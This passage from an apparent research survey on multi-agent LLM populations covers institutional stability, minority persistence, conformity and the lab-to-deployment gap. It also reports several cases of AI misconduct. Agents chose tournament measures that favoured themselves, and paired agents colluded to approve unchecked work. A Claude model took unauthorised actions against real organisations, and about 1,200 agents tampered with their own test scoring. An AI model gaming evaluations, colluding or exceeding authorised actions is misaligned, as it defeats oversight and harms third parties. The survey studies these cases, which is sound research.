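| Stop enforcing the rules | Whether cooperation depends on enforcement |
| Let members amend the rules | Whether they keep, improve or dismantle the institution |

A simple measure is the share of the benefit that remains:

(score after the change − score without the institution) / (score before the change − score without the institution)

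If a population scores 0.1 without the institution, 0.8 with it and 0.5 after the change, it has kept (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 57% of the benefit. If the change affects the resource, the researcher needs to remeasure the score without the institution under the new conditions. Otherwise, a drop caused by a less productive lake would be counted as a failure of the institution.

**Replacing members.** The researcher must decide what newcomers inherit, such as the written rules, the public record or their predecessors' notes. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) simulates a mining settlement in which a program checks every action before accepting it. The researchers erased the inhabitants' memories, fed them false information, and replaced the simple programs that controlled them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The amount of work done changed greatly, but the settlement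 never accepted the same work twice or recorded unfinished work as complete.

These guarantees held because the program applies the same checks to everyone, but such checks don't protect cooperation that depends on members' willingness. Marsden and colleagues also ran only three simulations per condition, and none of their agents tried to get around the checks.

Replacing an agent with a different model would be a stronger test of whether an institution lasts than replacing it with another copy of the same model. In the folk theorem for AI providers, cooperation survives even if every client is new in every round, because the providers remain the same.

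**Changing the resource.** Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish and limit themselves to 10 tons each. If the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons and they keep to the rule, they take 50 tons and leave 6, which double to 12, so they destroy the fishery without breaking their rule. Dividing half of the stock equally would preserve the lake and give each agent 5.6 tons, but in GovSim-SelfGovern that is less than an agent needs to survive. Compliance and survival therefore need separate measures. GovSim-SelfGovern used different runs for its three lakes, so it doesn't show how a group that had done well under abundance would have coped with a later decline.

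*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several studies of authority and punishment among AI agents and found none that withdrew enforcement partway through to see what happened to compliance. In the paper's own traffic simulation, agents broke rules to escape a fire and obeyed them again once it was over. But their instructions told them to obey unless breaking a rule was legitimate, which partly explains why they returned to compliance.

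The design of *Sticky Collusion* (2026) would suit this test, although it studies a harmful pattern. Two agents earn rewards for approving work that neither could have fully checked. At a chosen point, the rewards continue, stop without notice, stop with an announcement, or continue alongside a penalty. Other versions erase some or all of the agents' memories. Agents without this history reject such work, so any approval after the change comes from the pair's earlier experience. Removing an institution's enforcement both with and without an announcement is just as useful, because agents that don't know it has ended may keep obeying to avoid punishment.

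**Allowing amendments.** In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could add, change or repeal constitutional rules, while a control group had no constitution. An amendment passed if it had more votes for than against, not counting abstentions, so a single vote could change the constitution if everyone else abstained. Isolating the effect of amendments would also require a group with the same starting constitution and no power to change it.

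### Stability and entrenchment

An institution can last because it serves its members or because those who benefit from it can block any change. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which competing agents set up a performance tournament to decide who would continue. The losers stood down as agreed, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured it. A test that recorded only whether agents accepted the result would have counted the tournament as a stable institution.

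Requiring more votes to pass an amendment makes sudden changes harder, but it also protects bad rules. In the towns that Akkil and colleagues simulated, changing the constitution required 70% of the vote, so with ten agents, four could block a reform that the other six wanted.

The same vote could also remove a member, so a high threshold gives less protection than it appears to. Seven of the ten agents could expel the other three. If the 70% threshold then applied to the remaining agents, five of the seven could expel the other two, and four of those five could expel the fifth. The town would have shrunk from ten agents to four without anyone breaking a rule. A separate rule allowing expulsion only for a proven offence would prevent this, provided the majority could not repeal it.

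Researchers can measure the trade-off between allowing useful amendments and blocking harmful ones by proposing two kinds of amendments in otherwise identical populations. One would raise every member's payoff, and the other would benefit its proposers at everyone else's expense. Testing both under several voting thresholds would show how often populations adopt each kind. A threshold that blocks both keeps the constitution stable but also prevents members from improving it.

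## Measuring whether minorities persist

A population can keep its institutions and go on cooperating while its minorities disappear. It can lose any of four things without losing the others: a convention few agents use, an opinion few agents hold, a type of agent with few members, or that type's fair share of the group's gains. For example, when Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models, all eight agents of each model remained, but in almost every trial two of the three labels lost out to the third.

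### A measure for each kind of persistence

| What may persist | Measure | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A convention | Share of agents that use it; effective number of conventions | The same figures at the start |
| An opinion | Share of agents that state it in public; share that give it in private | The agents' answers before they heard from anyone |
| A type of agent | Its share of the population; percentage of runs in which it survives | Runs in which agents copy each other at random |
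| A fair share of gains | The type's share of the gains divided by its share of the population | 1, if all agents should gain equally |

The effective number of conventions is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If 60% of agents use one convention, 30% a second and 10% a third, it is

1 / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.46 = 2.17

A simple count would give 3, and so would this formula if the three shares were equal. The sum, 0.46, is also the chance that two agents picked at random from a large population use the same convention. Very small minorities hardly affect the result. For example, shares of 98% and 2% give 1.04. The result also stays the same if the second and third conventions swap shares, so a study should also report the minority's own share.

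A type of agent can die out by luck. In a Moran process with 12 agents and equal payoffs, a type that starts with three agents takes over in 25% of runs and disappears in the other 75%. Only a loss rate above 75% is evidence of selection against that type.

For the fourth measure, suppose two of ten agents belong to a minority type. The group earns 100 points more than it would without cooperation, and the two agents get 12 of them. Their ratio is 12% / 20% = 0.6, and the majority's is 88% / 80% = 1.1. If the two agents did 40% of the work, and fairness means dividing the points in proportion to work, their ratio is only 0.3. The researcher therefore has to choose the standard of fairness before seeing the results.

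Studies of minority opinions need an extra control, because researchers often create a minority by telling some agents what to think. According to earlier work reviewed in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents drift towards the model's own biases when told to argue a perspective. An instructed minority could therefore abandon its opinion without any pressure from the majority. Giving an agent the same instruction and questioning it alone for the same number of rounds would show how much of the change is due to this drift.

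### Names that survive on small networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming game also shows how many conventions survive. They used 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with three neighbours each, in eight networks and 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each. In four of the networks, any agent could reach any other in a few steps. The other four had tight clusters or long paths between agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these four "centralised", but "clustered" is clearer because none of their agents has more links than the others.

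After about 200 interactions, at least half of the runs had three or fewer of the ten letters left, but fewer than half had reached a single convention. More conventions survived on clustered networks than on the others, and a longer memory increased the number of surviving conventions on both kinds of network.

Memory had opposite effects on how quickly the populations settled. The table shows the average number of interactions before the count of conventions stayed close to its final level:

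| Network | Memory of two interactions | Memory of ten interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Not clustered | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered | 926 | 190 |

An agent in a cluster keeps meeting the same few partners, so a long memory soon fills with the local name. Each cluster then sticks with its name, which often differs from its neighbours'. When an agent remembers only two meetings, one meeting with an outsider replaces half of its memory, which may be why populations with such short memories took so long to settle. On the other networks, a long memory mostly preserved outdated names.

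In all eight networks, agents that linked different parts of the network matched their partners less often than other agents did. The failures to match that came from keeping several conventions therefore mainly affected the agents at the borders.

The study counted every letter that appeared in the last 50 interactions, so a letter that one agent tried once counted as much as one that half the population used. The effective number would distinguish these cases. Because runs were limited to 1,600 interactions, it is also unclear whether the remaining conventions were stable or slowly disappearing. When the researchers gave 240 of the choices to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%, but neither model played a full game.

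Network structure may matter less for factual claims than for arbitrary names. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), populations of four of the eight models tested came to agree confidently on false claims through discussion, regardless of network structure. A model may already lean towards one answer to a factual question, and that leaning would affect every neighbourhood at once.

In the same study, making 10% of the agents stubborn cut the share of runs that reached agreement from 91% to 17% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 83% with Gemma-4B, but the average opinion hardly moved. A critical-mass test such as that of Passaro and colleagues would count this as a failed takeover, even though the minority had prevented a consensus. The stubborn agents' own survival is not evidence that a minority view can persist, because they can't change their minds. Counting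 the ordinary agents who still agree with them at the end is more useful.

### Correct minorities in debates

Unlike the choice of a letter as a convention, some questions have a right answer, so researchers can also measure what a group loses when its minority gives way. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B. In most tasks, the agents first answered alone. They then saw each other's answers, reasons and confidence, and could revise their own in up to four more rounds.

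In a rescue, most agents are wrong at first, a minority is right, and the group ends with the right answer. In a suppression, the group overrides a correct minority and ends with a wrong answer. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Agents in the group | Debates with a rescue | Debates with a suppression | Rescues as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.87% | 11.37% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.11% | 14.67% | 22% |
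| 7 | 2.50% | 17.70% | 12% |

Suppression would become more common in larger groups even if their members listened equally well, because a larger group is more likely to contain a minority who are right when most are wrong. If each agent independently has a 40% chance of being right, 43% of groups of three and 68% of groups of seven contain such a minority. The values in the last column account for this and still fall by more than two thirds.

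Two other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. A lone correct agent faces two opponents in a group of three and six in a group of seven. The larger groups also included additional models, so size and composition changed together. A cleaner test would add copies of the models already present and compare minorities that are outnumbered by the same ratio.

Groups of every size recovered from a wrong first majority in about a fifth of debates, but in the larger groups few of these recoveries involved an agent that had been right from the start. Results also varied by subject. On ethical questions, groups suppressed correct minorities in 29% of debates and rescued them in 2%, although "correct" here means only that an answer matched the dataset's label.

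### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

An agent that joins the majority may have changed only its public statements. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 16 of the 20 agents in each scenario privately opposed a view that the other four supported. Conformity to that view still ranged from 64% to 94% across eight models. Counting only public statements would have made the opinion most agents privately held look like a minority view.

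Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, calculate how much of this silence a correct minority can survive. Their model uses three rates:

- *c* is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is the chance that an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer in private.
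- *γ* is the net rate at which seeing dissent moves agents towards the right answer.

Suppose nearly all agents are wrong, and a few privately hold the right answer. In each round, the share of agents that are right is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The second term represents agents that go along with the majority and then come to agree with it. The third represents agents that spoken dissent wins over. The correct minority grows if the third term is larger than the second, which means

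c < γ / (γ + a)

If *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. When agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the multiplier is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the minority grows by 16% per round. At 70%, the multiplier is 0.83 and the minority shrinks. If agents never adopt the answers they pretend to accept, *a* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so silence alone does not lock in a mistake.

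To estimate these rates, the researchers compared each agent's public answer with one it gave separately after being told nobody would see it. They tested nine models on problems where each agent held different clues. As predicted, teams further above their own threshold gained less from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside benchmarks but was unclear on the third. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

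Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered their threshold. When the researchers switched reasoning off, teams gained more from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answers and hold back those that pointed to other answers, so getting agents to state their disagreement is not always enough.

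The researchers also set the withholding rate themselves. When they forced agents always to withhold, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Preventing withholding helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the three other models in this test already said much the same in public as in private.

Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that a model's private answer is what it believes. The two answers come from separate calls made at the same moment, so *a* measures whether they match, not whether speaking changed the agent's private answer.

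### Dissent inside the model

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for dissent in a model's internal calculations. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. An agent that had correctly answered Madrid then read answers from three scripted peers, who all said Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, so any sign of Spain inside the model had to come from its own computation. They looked for these signs with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate state into the words it is close to producing.

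The last two columns cover only agents that gave in. They show how much more often the unstated step ranked among the lens's top 100 candidates than an unrelated place or institution did, in percentage points:

| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Unstated step detected, answer visible | Unstated step detected, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 | 43 |
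| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 | 25 |

All four models still worked out the original step while stating the majority's answer, although Llama barely did so when it could see its own earlier answer. This doesn't prove that they believed the original answer, so the researchers pushed the internal state of agents that had given in towards the unstated step. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated step. The abandoned view could therefore still influence the answer in at least the Qwen models. The intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

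The lens is better as a warning sign than for counting votes. In the first round of free debate between copies of a model, the answers read from inside the agents were slightly less accurate than their stated answers. A reading near zero is also ambiguous, because agents that simply followed an order to give a certain answer often showed no trace of the original step either.

### When the other agents belong to a group

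A minority's influence also depends on how its members are labelled. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions they had already answered correctly alone, then showed each model the answers of seven scripted participants. Labels placed the participants in the model's own group or another one. The labels were AI or human, the model's own family or GPT, and the meaningless teams Blue and Green.

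With no labels, models switched to a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time. These are the rates with labels, averaged over the three kinds of group. The "ally" is one participant who gives the right answer:

| Wrong majority belongs to | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

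Here, a correct ally from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake, whereas in Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If the effect in models carries over to real mixed populations, a lone agent from another company could strengthen the error it is trying to correct.

The evidence for model families is weaker than these averages suggest. Models followed a wrong majority from their own family 16.4% of the time, which was not reliably different from 13.3%, but a GPT majority only 6.9% of the time. The labels Blue and Green had a larger effect than those of real families. The participants were lines of text with labels attached, so the experiment measures reactions to labels rather than to how other models behave. Asking the models to reason first lowered the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the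 group effects.

The evidence is also mixed on whether more allies help a minority keep its answer. In earlier studies that Soffer and colleagues review, a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, and an even split nearly eliminated it. But on multiple-choice questions, a single correct ally made most models conform more. More opponents do not always make a model more likely to conform, either. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8%. Experiments should therefore vary the number of allies and the number of opponents separately.

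### Ways to protect a minority

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Opinions | Agents can't learn from each other before answering |
| Sparse contact | Conventions | Agents at the borders often fail to match |
| Separate groups | Conventions and types | The groups can't easily work together |
| Protected shares | Types | The group keeps members that may do badly or harm others |
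| Rules for overturning a vote | Correct opinions | Some correct majorities lose |

Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, and that the system combine these answers before discussion begins. The second step is essential because the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied also started with independent answers, but the final decision came from later rounds, after many agents had changed their answers. Showing each agent its own first answer may help too, since three of the four models Ni and Zou tested gave in less often when they could see theirs.

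Telling agents to resist their peers is less promising. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, 23 open models abandoned correct answers on 23% of multiple-choice questions and 71% of factual questions without answer options. Telling the models to trust their own answers reduced this but also made them reject peers who were right. An instruction to be honest about disagreement, like the one Mansuri and colleagues used, has a different aim, because an agent can voice its doubts and still change its mind.

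Sparse contact does not always protect a minority. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents each had three neighbours, but variety survived best where those neighbours formed clusters. Limited contact can also help a committed minority take over, as Passaro and colleagues found for most of their models.

Complete separation preserves existing differences but may not create new ones. Suppose four isolated groups each choose between two words. If the words are equally likely to win, the chance that all four groups choose the same one is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%. If the model's bias gives one word a 95% chance in each group, that chance rises to 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 81%. Large groups running on the same model often have such a bias, so they may adopt the same convention even when separated.

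A protected share is a minimum fraction of the population, such as 5%, that a type cannot fall below. It matters most under the replicator equation, where a type that reaches zero can't return. But it does not guarantee fair gains, because a protected type can survive while doing most of the work for little reward.

#### When to overturn a majority vote

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for siding with the minority. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions and split two against one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%). Always picking the correct side would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

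Minority Sentinel is a small statistical model whose inputs describe each debate, including how much support each side's reasoning received and whether the lone agent offered new arguments. It overturns a vote only when the estimated chance that the lone agent is right passes a threshold.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
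| Let GPT-4o judge the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

GPT-4o recovered more correct minorities than Minority Sentinel but overturned too many correct majorities. He et al. suggest that GPT-4o shares blind spots with the debaters. But GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might judge better.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because the researchers chose each benchmark's threshold using the same predictions they then scored. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The losses may also be too high, because the researchers counted the majority as right whenever the lone agent was wrong. On questions with more than two options, both sides may be wrong, and overturning the vote then does not lower accuracy.

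### Whether minorities should persist

Joel Leibo, first author of the Melting Pot paper, and colleagues argue for plural norms in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing … Quilt* (2025). They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough. An AI system built on that assumption would impose one set of values on communities that will go on disagreeing, which could provoke resistance and weaken trust. They propose that AI systems follow the norms of the context they are in, that communities be able to adapt the systems, and that many overlapping authorities govern them.

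A rival view puts more weight on agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought more clearly. Another objection is that protecting a group's norms can harm its members. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 1999 that special rights for cultural groups can leave women under rules they had little part in making. Communities with different norms also need some common rules for dealing with each other, so pluralism can't extend to everything.

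Minorities can also correct mistakes. In the debates He and colleagues studied, the lone agent was right about a quarter of the time, so deleting its answer would have lost useful information. But the majority was right far more often. These results support keeping the minority's answer on record and checking it, rather than simply following it.

How much a population loses by keeping several conventions depends on who meets whom. If three conventions have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, agents that meet at random match 46% of the time. In the naming game they would earn an average of 150 × 0.46 − 50 = 19 points per interaction, compared with 100 if everyone used the same convention. If 90% of meetings were between agents with the same convention, they would earn 150 × 0.9 − 50 = 85. Keeping three conventions can therefore reduce earnings much more in a market where anyone may trade with anyone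 than among teams that rarely interact.

Preserving a minority is hardest to justify when it gains at others' expense. Suppose a population of cooperators plays a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Reserving 10% of the population for defectors would lower the cooperators' average from 2 points to 1.8, while the defectors would average 2.8, so the rule would protect the agents that were already doing best. Researchers can detect this harm by comparing the majority's payoff with and without the minority.

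A minority that lowers the group's payoff today may still be useful if conditions change. To test this, a researcher could run the same population with and without a protected minority share, then change the payoffs partway through so that the minority's strategy becomes the better one. Protection has a net benefit if the protected population's gains after the change, relative to the unprotected one, exceed its losses before it.

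## Checking whether laboratory results hold in deployed agent populations

Most of the results so far come from short games in which the researcher chose the agents, the prompt and the payoffs. Deployed agents have private instructions from owners with different aims, and their tasks rarely come with a payoff table. A laboratory result is more likely to hold in deployment if it still holds when researchers vary the conditions that deployment would change. They can then compare the result with how agents behave in large running populations.

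### When agents recognise the game

The prisoner's dilemma is in many textbooks, so a model may defect because it learned in training that defection is rational, or cooperate because it learned about tit-for-tat. To test for this, a researcher can keep the payoffs but replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels and tell a different story.

A model might still recognise the numbers, so it helps to change the payoffs too. Suppose a researcher changes both the 0 and the 3 to 1.5 in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is always the better choice. The rest of the prompt can stay the same.

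| Choice in the original game | Choice in the altered game | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | The agent responds to the payoffs |
| Defect | Defect | It repeats the famous answer or misreads the payoffs |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | It cooperates by habit or values the other player's payoff |
| Cooperate | Defect | It chooses at random or misunderstands the game |

*FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for testing models in games, found that models were more selfish under harsher payoffs and more cooperative under milder ones, as theory predicts. But their choices also varied with the language of the prompt and the personality assigned to the agent. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes another test, which multiplies all the payoffs by the same number. This doesn't change which choice is better, so a change in play would be a reaction to the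 size of the numbers.

The story around a game can matter as much as its payoffs. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which changing the story dramatically changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Those models are old, but changing the GovSim story from fishing to rubbish removal also made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini.

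### When the prompt supplies the goal

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. This fairly tests whether contracts work on selfish agents, but it can't show how selfish the models would be without the instruction. Anagnou and Salge make a similar objection to studies of norms in which the experimenter supplies the stakes. Researchers can check this by running the same game with the goal, without it and with a different one. In the collective-risk game, adding one sentence about the player's own payoff ended nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless contributions.

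A goal can also come from a single agent's personality profile. *Guardrails Between Agents* rebuilt the simulated town of Emergence World and filled it with ten Grok agents. One of them, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". In five runs without rule enforcement, Anchor committed 152 of the 191 crimes. An average over the whole town would make Grok agents in general look violent. Running the town without Anchor's profile, or giving that profile to a different model, would show how much of the crime comes from those instructions.

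### When small changes matter

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends testing whether a claim still holds after small changes that different researchers might make without thinking. It applies this test to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying details such as how the instructions are framed and how past rounds are shown to agents.

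Settings outside the prompt, such as temperature, can also affect whether agents converge. De Nobili and colleagues found that Phi-3 14B agents at the lowest temperature had not agreed on a word after 175,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, the agents had cut their word lists to about one word each within roughly 10,000 interactions. Researchers who tested only one of these temperatures could have mistaken the result for a property of the model.

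More runs with the same prompt do not solve this problem. Suppose a researcher tries five wordings, with 200 independent games each, and finds cooperation rates of 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%. Treating these as 1,000 equivalent games gives an average of 60% with a margin of error of 3 points. But if the five wordings are a sample of all the reasonable ones, the margin is about 17 points. The wider margin is the relevant one for predicting how agents will behave under someone else's prompt.

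### When there are too few runs

The rebuilt town shows how much runs can differ. In one study, the researchers compared two versions that differed in how agents could prove a reported crime, with five runs of each:

| Pair of runs | Crimes, first version | Crimes, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 89 |
| 3 | 46 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| Total | 267 | 260 |

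A researcher who ran only the first pair would have concluded that the second version causes six times as much crime, while one who ran only the fifth would have thought that it almost eliminates crime.

Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If a population collapses in none of *n* independent runs, the true chance of collapse could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 10% after 30. CoopEval's three runs per combination are enough to estimate an average over many combinations, but not to rule out occasional failures in any one of them.

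### When the models or partners change

A newer model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, that model began the attack in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13%.

Replacing models also makes old results hard to check. The rebuilt town used Grok 4.20 because the original model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had been retired, so any difference in results could come from the model or from the town. As precautions, researchers can include at least one model with public weights, which anyone can keep and run again, and repeat the main condition on a current model shortly before publication.

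Deployed agents will also meet partners that nobody tested. To prepare for this, researchers can reserve some models for the final test and choose the prompt, memory length and other settings without them, much as the Concordia contest held back its final scenarios. Holding out whole model families is best, because a slightly different model from the same company may not be a new kind of partner.

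### Emergence World

Emergence World is still a simulation, but it is closer to deployment than a matrix game. Its ten agents have more than 120 tools and see live news and New York's weather. They have to earn energy to stay alive, and they can amend their constitution by vote. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and changed only the models. These are the results after 15 days, with the crime counts from Akkil and colleagues' public summary:

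| Model | Agents alive | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents kept their institutions running throughout and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. But 98% of the votes were in favour, which the researchers call a "rubber-stamp" pattern. The researchers also warn that the number of articles does not show whether anyone obeyed them. Agents in the mixed town approved a proposal to create a new agent, wrote a welcome protocol for it and marked the proposal as implemented, but the new agent never appeared.

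The paper reports that the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. This makes the public summary's claim that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" when they lived with other models look much weaker. With so few violations in one run, it is hard to tell a learned habit from an isolated incident.

The number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the summary, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain each other, but the deaths could also explain the change. A crime rate per action or per living agent would account for the deaths.

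Results from the mixed town also cannot fully separate the effect of a model from that of a role, because each agent had only one model and one role. Akkil and colleagues think that the model matters more, since an agent with the role of risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. However, the rates for the three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. Rotating the models among the roles over several runs would help to separate the two effects.

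Akkil and colleagues checked their measure of deception against the town's records. A language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the records confirmed only 12. In some of the false alarms, agents were truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. Researchers who rely on a language model as judge should check a sample of its verdicts against similar records.

#### An outside reconstruction

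*Guardrails Between Agents* is independent of Emergence World's makers, but it is not a replication. The researchers didn't have the original software, so they worked from the published prompts, profiles and logs. Their town had 39 tools and ran for two or three simulated days. They also designed the enforcement system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

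The reconstruction can't confirm that Grok agents become violent, because the researchers adjusted the town until the agents became violent. In the first two trial runs, every agent ran out of energy and died, so the researchers added paid work. They later made crime more rewarding, choosing the lowest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day.

In the original logs, agents in Emergence World appear to have died from lack of energy rather than violence, and some still had credits they could have spent on recharging. The survival figures may therefore reflect how well a model keeps track of a routine task as much as how peacefully its agents live together.

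### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is far larger than any of the laboratory populations. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers roughly its first 12 days, to 8 February 2026, using 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments. Moltbook had more than two million registered agents, but only 38,830 accounts wrote these posts.

The researchers studied whether agents adapt to the society around them. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and combined the embeddings with data on votes and replies.

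| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do posts become more alike? | Compare daily averages and individual posts | The averages became almost identical, but individual posts stayed diverse |
| Do agents learn from votes? | Check whether an agent's next ten posts move towards its best-rated recent posts and away from its worst-rated | No more than when votes are shuffled at random |
| Do agents influence each other? | Compare an agent's 20 posts before and after it comments on a post | They move no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day |
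| Do lasting leaders emerge? | Rank accounts each day by the attention they receive from other prominent accounts | The leading accounts kept changing |
| Do agents agree on who is influential? | Publish 45 posts asking for recommendations | 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations |

Li and colleagues conclude that a large population and frequent interaction are not enough to produce socialization. The tests on votes and comments are their best evidence, because both include a random baseline.

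The finding that Moltbook's average content quickly stabilised is weaker, since averages become steadier as the number of posts grows. Suppose any two posts have an average similarity of 0.1, whether or not they appear on the same day, and nothing about the society changes. With *N* posts a day, the similarity between two daily averages is about

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/N)

This gives 0.53 with ten posts a day, 0.92 with 100 and 0.999 with 10,000. Moltbook grew from almost nothing to tens of thousands of posts a day, so growth alone could explain the pattern. Comparing random samples of the same size from each day would remove this effect.

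The tests of individual agents also leave out most accounts. An agent needs at least 20 posts for the test on votes and 40 for the test on comments, but the average author wrote 7.5. Ten accounts wrote about 42% of all comments, so a few very active accounts can dominate the result if every comment counts equally.

Moltbook had no lasting leaders, but attention there may still have been uneven. Passaro and colleagues cite other research that found its interactions to be highly hierarchical. Both findings can be true if a different few accounts dominate each day. Such a network would still have hubs, but an attacker trying to change a convention would find them harder to identify in advance.

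#### Agents and their operators

People set up the agents on Moltbook, though Li and colleagues treat it as a society without human participants. The public posts do not show what these people told their agents to do. An agent that promotes a digital token for 12 days and ignores every reply may be bad at learning from others, or it may be following its owner's instructions exactly. An owner who reads other agents' posts and then rewrites the prompt can make it look as if the agent has learned from its peers.

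Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's model or initial prompt explains why its posts change so little. If the prompt is the reason, the study's main result is better evidence about the owners' instructions than about whether agents can influence each other. Those instructions may also explain the thousands of token-minting posts, which the researchers describe as emerging spontaneously.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could register their own agents, keep the agents' prompts fixed and hide all votes and replies from a randomly chosen half. If the agents that see reactions change more than those that don't, the reactions must have caused the difference. The researchers would also need to check that the votes and replies reach the model.

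### Comparing the field with the laboratory

The laboratory results with the clearest support are those on trade between stronger and weaker models. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees and closed 186 deals in a week. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models did not notice that they were doing worse. Emergence World also supports the Hierarchical Game's finding that agents rarely keep political bargains. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade favours for votes, but the records confirm only two completed trades across all five towns.

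Coordinated cheating has also happened outside planned experiments. Passaro and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own test. This led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident fits Vaid's finding that cheating spreads between agents, but the totals don't show how many agents would have cheated alone.

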